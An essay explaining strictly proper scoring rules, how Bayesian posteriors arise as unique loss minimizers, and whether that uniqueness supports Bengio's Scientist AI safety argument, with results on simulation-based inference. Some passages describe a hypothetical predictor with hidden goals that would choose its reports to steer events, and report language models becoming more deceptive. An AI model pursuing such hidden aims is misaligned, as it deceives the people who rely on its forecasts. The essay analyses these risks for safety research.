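# Strictly proper training objectives and the uniqueness of the Bayesian optimum

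## Scoring rules with one best answer, and the safety claim built on them

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the event that then happens, and returns a single number, either a penalty or a reward. Scoring rules come from meteorology, where they were used to judge weather forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces how they spread to economics, where researchers use them to elicit people's beliefs, and to machine learning. In machine learning, a scoring rule can be a training objective, which means that an automatic procedure adjusts a neural network's weights (its internal numbers) a little at a time to lower the average penalty. Some scoring rules are strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probability gives a lower expected penalty than any other report. This property suits all of these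 uses.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award and founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero, has proposed an approach to safe artificial intelligence based on training objectives with a single best answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the proposed system Scientist AI. It answers questions with probabilities and is designed to pursue no goals. The rough argument is that if training has exactly one best outcome, and that outcome is the answer Bayesian probability theory prescribes for every question, then a fully trained system cannot choose its answers, and so cannot choose them to serve a hidden purpose. Whether this argument holds depends on exactly what such an optimum determines and what it leaves open.

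### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

Bayesian reasoning begins with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before the data come in. Suppose a machine either jams or runs each day. Under theory A it jams with probability 0.8, and under theory B with probability 0.4. The prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. On Monday the machine jams. We then multiply each theory's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of a jam under that theory. This gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for A and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for B. Dividing both by their sum, 0.64, makes them add up to one and gives the posterior, which is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

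For Tuesday, the posterior predictive averages the theories' answers by their posterior weights, giving 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. A forecaster who kept only the better-supported theory would report 0.8. Bengio and colleagues consider that kind of commitment a safety hazard. They argue that under ordinary training methods, a network that puts all its belief in one explanation does just as well as one that spreads it over several. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, a cautious system should average over both rather than pick one arbitrarily.

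The number 0.7 is correct relative to a prior. Had the two theories started with equal weight, the same Monday would have given posteriors of two thirds and one third, and a forecast of about 0.67. The prior in the Scientist AI proposal favours short theories. Each additional bit needed to state a theory halves its weight, so a theory ten bits longer starts with 1/1024 of the weight. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose that language is an important question.

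The arithmetic is trivial with two theories, but nobody can carry out the sum over all the theories that one could write down about the world. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a neural network to approximate the result. To do this, they need a training objective whose optimum is exactly the Bayesian answer.

### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

The most common objective for probability forecasts is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster reports a 0.9 probability that a machine will jam, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats if it jams and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats if it runs, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The loss is large for confident errors and infinite when something happens that the forecaster gave a probability of zero.

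Let p(y) be the true probability of outcome y and q(y) the reported one. The expected log loss is the average over outcomes, each with its true weight:

expected log loss = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits this into two parts:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The part −Σ p(y) ln p(y) is the entropy of p. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the forecaster cannot change it because it does not depend on q. The remaining part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the extra loss from reporting q when the truth is p.

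We still need to show that this extra loss is never negative and is zero only for the true report. For every positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. We set t = q(y)/p(y), multiply by p(y), and sum over all outcomes that can occur. The left side becomes −KL(p‖q), and the right side becomes the total of q over those outcomes minus the total of p, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So KL(p‖q) ≥ 0. Equality requires q(y) = p(y) for every outcome that can occur, and since those probabilities already add up to one, q must be zero for all other outcomes. The KL divergence is therefore zero only if q = p, so the true distribution is the only minimizer of the expected log loss.

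For the machine, with a true probability of 0.7, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611 nats, which is the lowest expected loss any forecaster can achieve. A forecaster who reports 0.9 has an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765 nats. The difference of 0.154 nats is KL(p‖q).

The proof does not depend on where p comes from. The result concerns accuracy when p is a frequency in the world, and honesty when p is the forecaster's own belief, since a forecaster who wants to keep her expected penalty low does best to report exactly what she thinks. The early literature was mostly about honesty. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Glenn Brier was trying in 1950 to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

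### Strict propriety, and losses that lack it

S(q, p) is the expected penalty for reporting q when the truth is p. A scoring rule is proper if S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for all p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can have many best answers.

Many natural-looking losses are not even proper. The absolute error scores a report q for a yes/no event as the distance between q and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. When the true probability is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling as q rises to 1. A false claim of certainty therefore has an expected loss of 0.30, lower than the 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7. The standard reference on the subject, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007), discusses the same defect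 in the linear score, a reward equal to the probability (or probability density) that the forecaster gave to the outcome. For a yes/no event, the absolute error is one minus this reward. Gneiting and Raftery show that when the true distribution is standard normal, a forecaster can expect a higher reward from announcing a narrow flat distribution around zero than from announcing the normal distribution itself.

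The Brier score corrects the flaw in the absolute error by squaring it. For a yes/no event, the score is (q − y)², where y is 1 or 0, and its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which corresponds to the entropy term in the expected log loss, and (q − p)² is zero only at q = p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, like the log loss, but its penalty is finite even for the most confident mistake.

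Gneiting and Raftery give another example, the zero-one score, which depends only on whether the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurred. It is proper but not strictly proper. The table gives the expected penalty under all four rules when the true probability is 0.7.

| Report for "yes" | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute error | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
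| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the zero-one score, every report above one half receives the same score. A network that minimizes it could therefore output either 0.51 or 0.99 for the same question, and something other than the objective would determine which. The safety argument holds only if the objective rules out this freedom.

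There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a theorem describes them all. In the yes/no case, it can be shown on a graph. For each true probability p, plot the lowest expected loss that anyone can achieve. For the log loss, this curve is the entropy, which is zero at both ends and 0.693 in the middle. Now hold a report q fixed and let p vary. The expected loss of that report is p times its loss for yes plus (1 − p) times its loss for no, which is a straight line. Strict propriety requires this line to touch the curve at q and lie above it everywhere else, so the line is a tangent. For the log loss, the tangent at 0.9 has height 0.325 there and slope −2.197. Its height at 0.7 is therefore 0.325 + 0.2 × 2.197, which matches the 0.765 calculated above up to rounding. The vertical distance from the tangent down to the curve is the KL divergence.

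Conversely, any strictly concave arch defines a strictly proper rule. For each possible report, the loss is the height of the arch's tangent at that report, measured at p = 1 if the answer is yes and at p = 0 if it is no. The arch for the Brier score is the parabola p(1 − p). The arch for the zero-one score consists of two straight slopes, and a line tangent to a slope at one point touches all of it, which is why so many reports tie.

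Gneiting and Raftery prove the statement for forecasts over general sets of outcomes. They count scores as rewards and not as penalties, so the arch turns upside down and becomes a convex function G. For a finite list of outcomes, a regular scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if some strictly convex G exists such that the reward for reporting the vector of probabilities p when outcome i happens is

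S(p, i) = G(p) − ⟨G′(p), p⟩ + G′ᵢ(p)

Here G′(p) is the slope of G at p (a subgradient, where G has a corner), G′ᵢ(p) is its i-th component, and the angle brackets denote the sum of products of components. "Regular" means that rewards are finite, except that the reward may be minus infinity if the forecaster gave the outcome probability zero. This finite version goes back to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it.

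The uniqueness result extends from single forecasts to trained networks, which give a different forecast for each input. Let X be the input and Y the outcome, and let the network report a distribution over Y for each value of X. Waghmare and Ziegel state that, under a strictly proper rule, the network minimizes the expected loss over X and Y jointly if and only if it reports the true conditional distribution of Y given X, for all inputs except a set that has probability zero. If Y is a hypothesis that a designer draws from the prior, and X is data that the hypothesis then generates, this conditional distribution is the Bayesian posterior, and no other report minimizes the loss.

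The clause about probability zero means that the loss does not constrain what the network reports on inputs that never occur in training.

### How uniqueness becomes a safety claim

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, all of which come in degrees. They hold that a system needs all three to pose the danger of escaping human control, and they try to restrict both affordances and goal-directedness for redundancy. The uniqueness of the optimum matters mainly for restricting affordances. Their Scientist AI consists of a world model, which generates weighted theories about the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. It only reports probabilities, but people act on reports, so a system that could choose between reports could influence events.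 Their central claim is therefore that the system has no "degrees of freedom in its choice of output", because the output has to be the best possible estimate of a conditional probability.

The 2025 paper does without equations, and one has to assemble the argument from several of its sections. It seems to go as follows:

1. A system that only answers questions can influence the world only through its answers.
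2. For each consistent question there is one correct probability, given the world model.
3. The training objective is at its global optimum only when the network reports that probability for every question.
4. So at the optimum no alternative answer is equally good, and a hidden process that aimed to steer events would have nothing to choose between.
5. More computing power brings the trained network closer to the optimum, and therefore makes it safer.

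In section 3.5.2, Bengio and colleagues base their claim about the global optimum on several training methods, including GFlowNets, which are networks that build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to a given positive score. They write that when a GFlowNet's loss is exactly zero, the network produces the desired conditional probabilities, and that this solution is unique apart from avoidable special cases. GFlowNet losses can reach zero because they measure a mismatch with the target, whereas the minimum expected log loss is the entropy, 0.611 in the example. For both kinds of objective, only one set of reported probabilities attains the minimum.

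Bengio has also presented this conclusion to general audiences. In his essay *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, he writes that completely minimizing the training objective would deliver "uniquely correct" conditional probabilities, so that more computing power makes the system both safer and more accurate. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described an objective "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor" and said that such predictors have no hidden or implicit goals. He and his colleagues contrast them with today's language models, which, in their reading of the evidence, show more deception as developers train them with more compute.

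The mathematics of the previous pages supports the claim about the global optimum, provided that the objective is strictly proper or has an equivalent property. The safety claim needs the best answer to be correct as well as unique. Absolute error also has a single best answer in the example, but that answer is 1, while the true probability is 0.7. Bengio and colleagues offer another case. They say that a classifier trained with ordinary log likelihood has no preference between outcomes, but that one whose designer gives twice as much weight to one class does. If we double the weight on "yes" in the example, the loss again has exactly one minimizer, at 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. The system would have no freedom in its output and would overstate the probability every time. Strict propriety ensures both uniqueness and correctness, relative to the distribution over which the designer takes the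 expectation, and that distribution includes a prior that somebody had to choose.

Bengio and colleagues discuss an exception to uniqueness in their section 3.7.3. A conditional probability is the probability that two things hold together, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined. For example, any answer satisfies the training objective when the question is how likely a machine is to jam on Tuesday given that it both jammed and did not jam on Monday. This concerns them because a hidden process could choose among the equally good answers. They propose keeping questions consistent and having a second instance of the system check whether releasing an answer could do harm.

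The exception covers more than contradictory questions. By Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem, the minimum determines the answers only on inputs that the training distribution covers. A question can be consistent and have a well-defined correct probability, yet still lie outside that coverage. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the inference machine partly on synthetic examples from its own world model, which lets a designer widen the coverage as far as available compute allows. This is a sensible approach, but it depends on how someone chooses the examples, and strict propriety is no substitute for that choice.

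The uniqueness result describes only the optimum, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the learned network will not be a global optimum. Limiting the resulting errors is part of their research plan. The loss is flat near the minimum. In the example, reporting 0.76 instead of 0.70 raises the expected loss by 0.009 nats, about a sixteenth of the increase from reporting 0.90. The objective is also an average, so if one question in a million is the one that matters, reporting 0.90 on that question alone raises the average loss by 0.00000015 nats. Networks with nearly minimal loss can therefore still give different answers, and a low average loss does not guarantee a small error on the questions that matter.

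Bengio appears to see this himself, since he added a different kind of argument in a November 2025 talk. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares a predictor with hidden aims to a player who wins at Go by making random moves. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about a hundred moves, the chance of winning is 0.01 to the power of 100, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He claims that predictors that bias their answers in the coordinated way a difficult goal requires are similarly rare, and that training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This argument is about how training selects among imperfect predictors, and it would be unnecessary if uniqueness at the optimum were enough to support the safety claim.

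### Outputs, weights and computation

The theorem's uniqueness claim applies only to a network's outputs, the probabilities it reports for each question, and not to its weights or the computation that produces those reports. A scoring rule depends only on the reported probability and the outcome, so two networks that report the same probability for every question have the same loss, no matter how much they differ inside.

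The weights are not unique. A typical network contains layers of units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. A network with many units allows an enormous number of such rearrangements. A global minimizer in the theorem's sense is therefore a function from questions to probabilities, and many settings of the weights can implement it.

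Exchanging units only relabels a computation, but programs can also reach the same forecast by different computations. For the forecast of 0.7 for Tuesday, one program stores both theories, updates their weights after Monday and averages. Another looks up 0.7 in a table. A third might model the people who will read the forecast, work out which report would bring about a result it favours, find that any departure from 0.7 would raise its loss, and report 0.7. All three have an expected log loss of 0.611 nats, so a strictly proper objective does not favour the first program over the third, although other factors might, such as the size of the network or the way training proceeds.

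If a system is exactly at the optimum and the questions are within the coverage of training, it matters little which of the three programs the weights encode. Whatever the third program favours, it gives the same reports as an honest calculation, so its aims have no effect on them. The claim about degrees of freedom holds to that extent. The claim that such a predictor has no hidden goals is stronger, because it is about the computation, and it does not follow from a theorem about outputs. The theorem implies only that hidden goals, if there are any, cannot change the answers that the optimum fixes. They could still affect answers to questions that training never covered, or the small errors that a nearly optimal network is free to make, and in those cases the difference between the three programs would matter a great deal.

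LawZero's later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires an objective whose exact minimum is reached when the predictor equals the posterior. It still lists as a remaining concern that an optimizer inside the network's weights could steer safety-critical outputs.

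## A network trained on simulated parameters and data

An objective minimized by the Bayesian posterior is useful only if the loss can be computed without knowing the posterior. Scientists who work with simulators have a method for doing this. A simulator is a program that takes parameters, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, and produces artificial data, such as the signal a gravitational-wave detector would record. Running the simulator is routine, but inferring the probable masses from a signal is often infeasible. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the signal under each pair of masses, and computing that would mean summing over every random path the program could have taken.

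Neural posterior estimation, which goes back to a 2016 paper by George Papamakarios and Iain Murray, needs only forward runs. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a parameter θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θ to obtain data x.
3. Give x to the network, which reports a probability distribution q(θ|x) over parameters.
4. Compute the log loss −ln q(θ|x) for the θ from step 1, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

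Each training round uses a new pair of parameter and data. After training, the network gives its answer for any x in a single pass. This is called amortized inference because most of the computation happens once, during training, instead of being repeated for each new x.

### Two coins

Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. We pick one at random, flip it once, and train a network to report which coin it was. Of 1,000 simulated pairs, about 500 come from each coin. The 0.8 coin produces about 400 heads and the 0.2 coin about 100, so the network sees heads about 500 times, and in 400 of those cases the right answer is the 0.8 coin. If it reports probability q for the 0.8 coin whenever it sees heads, its total loss on these pairs is

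−400 ln q − 100 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest where 400/q = 100/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the same number, (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Training doesn't require calculating that fraction, because it is the share of 0.8 coins among the runs that showed heads.

The prior affects the best report through how often the simulator uses each coin. If only one draw in ten picks the 0.8 coin, then 1,000 pairs contain about 80 heads from it and 180 from the other. The best report after heads then falls to 80/260, or about 0.31, even though the loss and the network are the same as before.

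### Why the minimizer is the posterior

The general argument needs one line more than the proof for a single forecast. The simulator produces the pair (θ, x) with probability p(θ) p(x|θ), so

expected loss = Σ p(θ) p(x|θ) [−ln q(θ|x)]

where the sum runs over all θ and x. The joint probability p(θ) p(x|θ) also equals p(x) p(θ|x), and this identity is all of Bayes' rule that the method uses. We substitute it and collect the terms that share the same x:

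expected loss = Σ p(x) { Σ p(θ|x) [−ln q(θ|x)] }

The braces contain the expected log loss of the report q(·|x) when the truth is the posterior p(·|x). We know that this splits into an entropy and a KL divergence, which gives

expected loss = Σ p(x) H(p(·|x)) + Σ p(x) KL(p(·|x)‖q(·|x))

The entropy term does not depend on the network. The other term is the average KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's output, and it is zero only if the two agree for every x with positive probability. For the two equally likely coins, the entropy term is 0.500 nats. A network that outputs 0.5 regardless of the flip has a loss of 0.693 nats, so its average KL divergence is 0.193 nats.

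Nobody knows the constant in a real problem, so the training loss alone does not show how far the network is from the posterior. A loss of 0.52 could come from a nearly perfect network or from a poor one on an easier problem. We can still compare two methods on the same problem, because the constant cancels when we subtract their losses.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to prediction. Its prior-data fitted networks take a whole data set and a new query point as input, and output a distribution over the answer at that point. To train one, we draw a task from a prior over tasks, generate a data set from it, hide one of the answers and score the network by log loss on the hidden answer. In the coin example, we would flip the chosen coin twice and have the network predict the second flip from the first. Of the 500 runs that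 begin with heads, 400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 340 continue with heads, so the best prediction is 340/500 = 0.68. This is the posterior predictive probability of heads, and the network reaches it without representing the posterior over coins.

### What the result assumes

Müller and colleagues prove that the minimizer of the loss equals the exact posterior predictive if some setting of the weights can produce it. Without that condition, the loss can still have a unique minimizer, but it can differ from the exact answer. Suppose the posterior has two narrow peaks of equal weight, at −2 and 2, but the network can only output normal distributions. The best normal distribution under the log loss has the same mean and variance as the true posterior, so it is centred at 0, where the posterior has almost no probability.

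The derivation also concerns the expected loss over all the pairs the simulator can produce. Drawing new pairs in every round gives unbiased estimates of this loss, which is why Müller and colleagues remark that their training problem does not allow overfitting and that a lower training loss always means a closer match to the exact posterior. A network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of pairs instead minimizes the average loss over that set, which has a different minimizer.

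Minimizing the expected loss determines the network's output only for inputs that the simulator can produce. Such an input can also come from a source that was not simulated. If someone flips a fair coin and gets heads, the network assigns probability 0.8 to the 0.8 coin, which is the correct posterior only if the two simulated coins are the only possibilities.

For the Scientist AI, the world model would take the place of the simulator. Bengio and colleagues write that the inference machine could in principle learn from synthetic data alone, and that only computation would then limit its accuracy. They give the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although strong play requires a large network trained on games generated from those rules. They mainly propose GFlowNets, but the log loss on simulated pairs is the simplest objective with the property they need. Unlimited simulations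 would meet the condition about fresh data, but they would not ensure that the network is expressive enough or that the world model is true.

### How close trained networks come

To measure how close a trained network comes to the exact posterior, researchers need problems where they can calculate that posterior by other means. Müller and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth curves and have a closed formula for the posterior predictive. They plotted the network's means and confidence bands against the exact ones, and the two were so close that they used arrows to mark the differences. The match held for data sets of up to 2,000 examples and improved with more training. When they added uncertainty about the smoothness of the curves, there was no longer a closed formula, but by comparing losses they still showed that the network was closer to the exact posterior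 predictive than two standard approximations. The network was also more than 200 times as fast as the quicker of the two.

*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TabPFN family of these networks, including a version that Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, dominates benchmarks for prediction on tabular data. That success is evidence that the designers chose a useful prior. It is weaker evidence that the networks match the posterior, because nobody knows the exact posterior for a real table.

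Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tasks to check the match. In one, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one pairing of twenty inputs with twenty outputs, one pair at a time. The exact forecast for the next output gives equal probability to every value that has not yet appeared. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, so a network cannot succeed by memorizing them. A transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 2.67 million weights came within 0.00082 nats of the exact forecast on 2,000 new sequences. Reporting 0.72 for a yes/no event with true probability 0.70 gives about the same error.

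The KL divergence of 0.00082 should be read only as an order of magnitude, because it is inconsistent with another number in the paper. For the same forecasts, the paper gives a total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) of 0.027, but Pinsker's inequality allows at most 0.020 at that divergence. Either one of the numbers is wrong or one of the measures is defined in a nonstandard way. On a regression task with three unknown coefficients and six noisy observations, the divergence was 0.034 nats, comparable to reporting a probability of 0.81 when the correct one is 0.70. So small networks can come close to an exact posterior, but even on a simple continuous problem the gap is large enough to matter to someone who acts on the forecast.

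Another of their tasks, directly relevant to coverage, used a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states (five in this case) and emits a symbol at each step. Agarwal and colleagues trained on sequences of 20 steps and compared the entropy of the network's forecasts with that of the exact forecasts. Matching entropy is necessary but not sufficient for the forecasts to be the same. They repeated the test on a variant of the network without attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions, in its top two layers.

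| Average error in entropy, in bits | 20 steps (as in training) | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.00157 | 0.555 | 1.79 |

On sequences of the trained length, both networks are within 0.002 bits of the exact answer, so the training objective barely distinguishes them. At 50 steps, the variant's error is 1.79 bits. For comparison, the entropy of a forecast over five symbols is at most 2.32 bits. Bayes' rule determines the answer at 50 steps just as it does at 20, but the training objective did not score forecasts at 50 steps, so the output there depended on the network's design. Chance seems to have mattered less than design, since five full transformers with different random starting weights had almost the same errors at every length.

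The architecture mattered within the trained range too, even though the Bayesian forecast was the unique minimum of every network's objective. Multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without attention, had almost exactly as many weights as the transformer and the same objective, yet missed the exact entropy by 1.85 bits on the pairing task. Two transformers of nearly the same size also differed widely. The one in the table had an error of 0.000075 bits, while another, which Agarwal and colleagues trained to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task.

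Reuter and colleagues tried to estimate the full posterior over several unknown quantities at once, which is harder. They replaced the log loss with flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity field that turns random noise into samples from the posterior. Its training error is a squared distance and, like the log loss, requires only simulated pairs. They trained a separate network for each of several versions of three standard statistical models, and tested them on 50 synthetic and 17 real data sets. For each data set, they drew 1,000 samples from the network and compared them with samples from the exact posterior where a formula exists, and otherwise with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow reference method. They made the comparison by training a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. The score is 0.5 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 if it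 separates them perfectly. The last column gives the best score among conventional methods that fit a distribution to each posterior separately.

| Statistical model | Data | Trained network | Best conventional approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | synthetic | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| | real | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis | synthetic | 0.568 | 0.987 |
| | real | 0.751 | 0.902 |
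| Gaussian mixtures | synthetic | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| | real | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The networks outperform the competing methods in every row, but their samples are never indistinguishable from the reference. The worst scores are for mixtures, whose posteriors have several peaks. The bell-curve problem also appeared in practice when Reuter and colleagues restricted the network's output to a multivariate normal distribution, which made the approximation clearly worse. Quality was fairly stable under mild shifts between training and test data but degraded as the shifts grew.

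*Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator on the task of estimating many unknown quantities whose common prior is itself uncertain. The test uses cases with only 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors, where the exact estimator is easy to compute. The transformer's distance from the exact estimator was small compared with the exact estimator's own regret, which is its loss from not knowing the right prior. But the researchers had selected candidate priors for which that regret would be reasonably large, so the small ratio is weaker evidence of a small absolute error than it first appears.

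### Errors on the overconfident side

The classifier score can be the same for an approximation that is too narrow and one that is too wide. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, construct an example of each, and both score 0.7. The difference matters to a scientist because an approximation that is too wide fails to exclude some wrong parameter values, while one that is too narrow excludes values that may be true. It matters equally for a system that is supposed to warn of harm, since Bengio and colleagues chose the Bayesian approach largely to avoid overconfident predictions.

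Hermans and colleagues therefore measured coverage. From each reported posterior, they took the smallest region that holds, say, 95% of the probability, and counted how often it contained the parameter used to simulate the data. If it does so less than 95% of the time, the network is overconfident. In the coin example, if a network reports a probability of 0.97 for the 0.8 coin after heads, its 95% region contains only that coin and is wrong one time in five.

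They ran this test on seven problems, from a toy example to black-hole mergers, using 1,024 to 131,072 training simulations. For amortized networks, they checked coverage on at least 5,000 new simulated cases. Every method they tried, including neural posterior estimation and older methods without neural networks, was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, which is consistent with the claim that more computation brings a network nearer to the posterior, but using many simulations did not always prevent it. These experiments did not meet the condition about fresh data, because training went through a limited set of simulations 100 times. Real simulators are often too slow to supply new data throughout training.

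A network can have good coverage and still give a poor posterior. If it returns the prior whatever the data, its coverage is perfect even though it has learned nothing. Coverage is also an average, so it can be good even when errors in individual cases are large.

As a remedy, Hermans and colleagues tested averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks. This raised coverage consistently, though sometimes not enough. Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, changed the objective instead. In neural ratio estimation, a classifier learns to tell matching pairs of parameter and data from randomly matched ones, and its output yields the posterior. They added a balancing condition that the exact solution already satisfies, so the optimum is unchanged, but imperfect networks produce more uncertain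 posteriors when simulations are few. The resulting posteriors were conservative, meaning that coverage was at least as high as it should be, on every benchmark and budget they tested. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, extended the condition to neural posterior estimation and other methods that output a probability density, whose posteriors also tended to be conservative.

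Two objectives can thus have the same optimum but differ in whether a real network tends to be underconfident or overconfident. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), looking back on this line of work, calls perfect approximations unfeasible and argues that avoiding overconfidence is the realistic goal.

*Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes a transformer trained to fill in hidden parameters or data. When only the parameters are hidden, it learns to estimate the posterior, and when only the data are hidden, it learns to estimate the likelihood. The researchers found that training more often on these two tasks tended to make the network overconfident, while hiding all parameters and data together more often improved generalization. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, the proportions of these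 tasks would make no difference, because each task has its own correct answer regardless of how often it appears in training. But the researchers trained their network on only 1,000 draws from the prior.

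## Training on a finite dataset: the exact minimizer can be the wrong answer

The uniqueness theorem applies to the expected loss, which is the average over every example the source could produce. When a simulator supplies the examples, training can estimate this average as closely as computing time allows. But most networks learn from a fixed dataset, and training lowers their average loss over that dataset instead. Each average has its own unique minimizer, and the two minimizers can be very different.

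### Population risk and empirical risk

Let p(x, y) be the probability that the source produces input x together with answer y. The population risk of a network q is its expected loss over the source:

population risk = Σ p(x, y) [−ln q(y|x)]

The empirical risk is its average loss over a dataset of n recorded pairs:

empirical risk = (1/n) Σᵢ [−ln q(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

The empirical risk is the population risk we would have if the data came from the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n recorded pairs probability 1/n. Strict propriety holds whatever the true distribution is, so the unique minimizer of the empirical risk gives each answer the share it has among the recorded pairs with the same input.

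Consider again the network that reports which of two equally likely coins produced a flip, where one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Suppose the training set is three heads, all from the 0.8 coin. Among training sets of three heads, this happens with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If the network reports probability q for the 0.8 coin after heads, its empirical risk is −ln q, which is minimized at q = 1, where it is zero. But one head in five comes from the other coin, to which a network that reports q = 1 gives probability zero, so its population risk is infinite. The correct report, q = 0.8, has a higher empirical risk of 0.223 nats.

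No training set of three heads would have led to the correct report, because the fraction of heads that came from the 0.8 coin can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The set also contains no tails, so the network's report after tails doesn't affect the empirical risk.

More flips solve the problem here. Among 1,000 heads, the share that came from the 0.8 coin is typically within about 0.013 of 0.8, and the resulting error adds about 0.0005 nats to the expected loss after heads. This works because the same input, heads, keeps recurring, whereas a photograph or a paragraph hardly ever recurs exactly. If every input appears only once, each recorded answer has a share of 1 for its input, so the exact minimizer assigns it probability 1, however large the dataset is.

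### Three targets

Whether minimizing log loss recovers the true distribution depends on which distribution we average the loss over, and three candidates are easy to confuse. Suppose someone picks one of the two coins at random and flips it repeatedly, and a forecaster has to give the probability that the next flip is heads. The coin picked is the 0.8 coin, and every flip so far has been heads.

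| Objective | Unique minimizer | Forecast after one head | Forecast after three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss on new flips of this coin | true distribution | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected log loss over simulated coins and flips | Bayesian posterior predictive | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Average log loss on the recorded flips | empirical distribution | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Computing the expected loss on new flips of this coin requires knowing which coin it is. The simulated objective requires only a prior and a simulator, and its minimizer is the best forecast given the available evidence. The average loss over recorded flips is the easiest to compute because it requires neither a prior nor a simulator, but its minimizer is the worst forecast of the three.

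As the number of flips grows, all three forecasts approach 0.80, although the posterior predictive does so only if the prior gives the true coin some weight. The saying about log loss is therefore correct with unlimited data. But an exact minimizer of the training loss on finite data reproduces the records, so whether a network does better than that depends on what keeps it from reaching the minimum.

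### Diffusion models and their training images

Image diffusion models are a large-scale example of this. During training, a program adds random noise to a training image, and the network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one under a squared-error loss. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

The squared error also has a single minimizer, which is the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their posterior probabilities. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) shows that the KL divergence from the true distribution of images to the generated one is at most the network's excess squared error, summed over all noise levels with a weight of 1/σ³, where σ is the size of the noise. If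 the excess error is zero at every level, the network generates exactly the true distribution.

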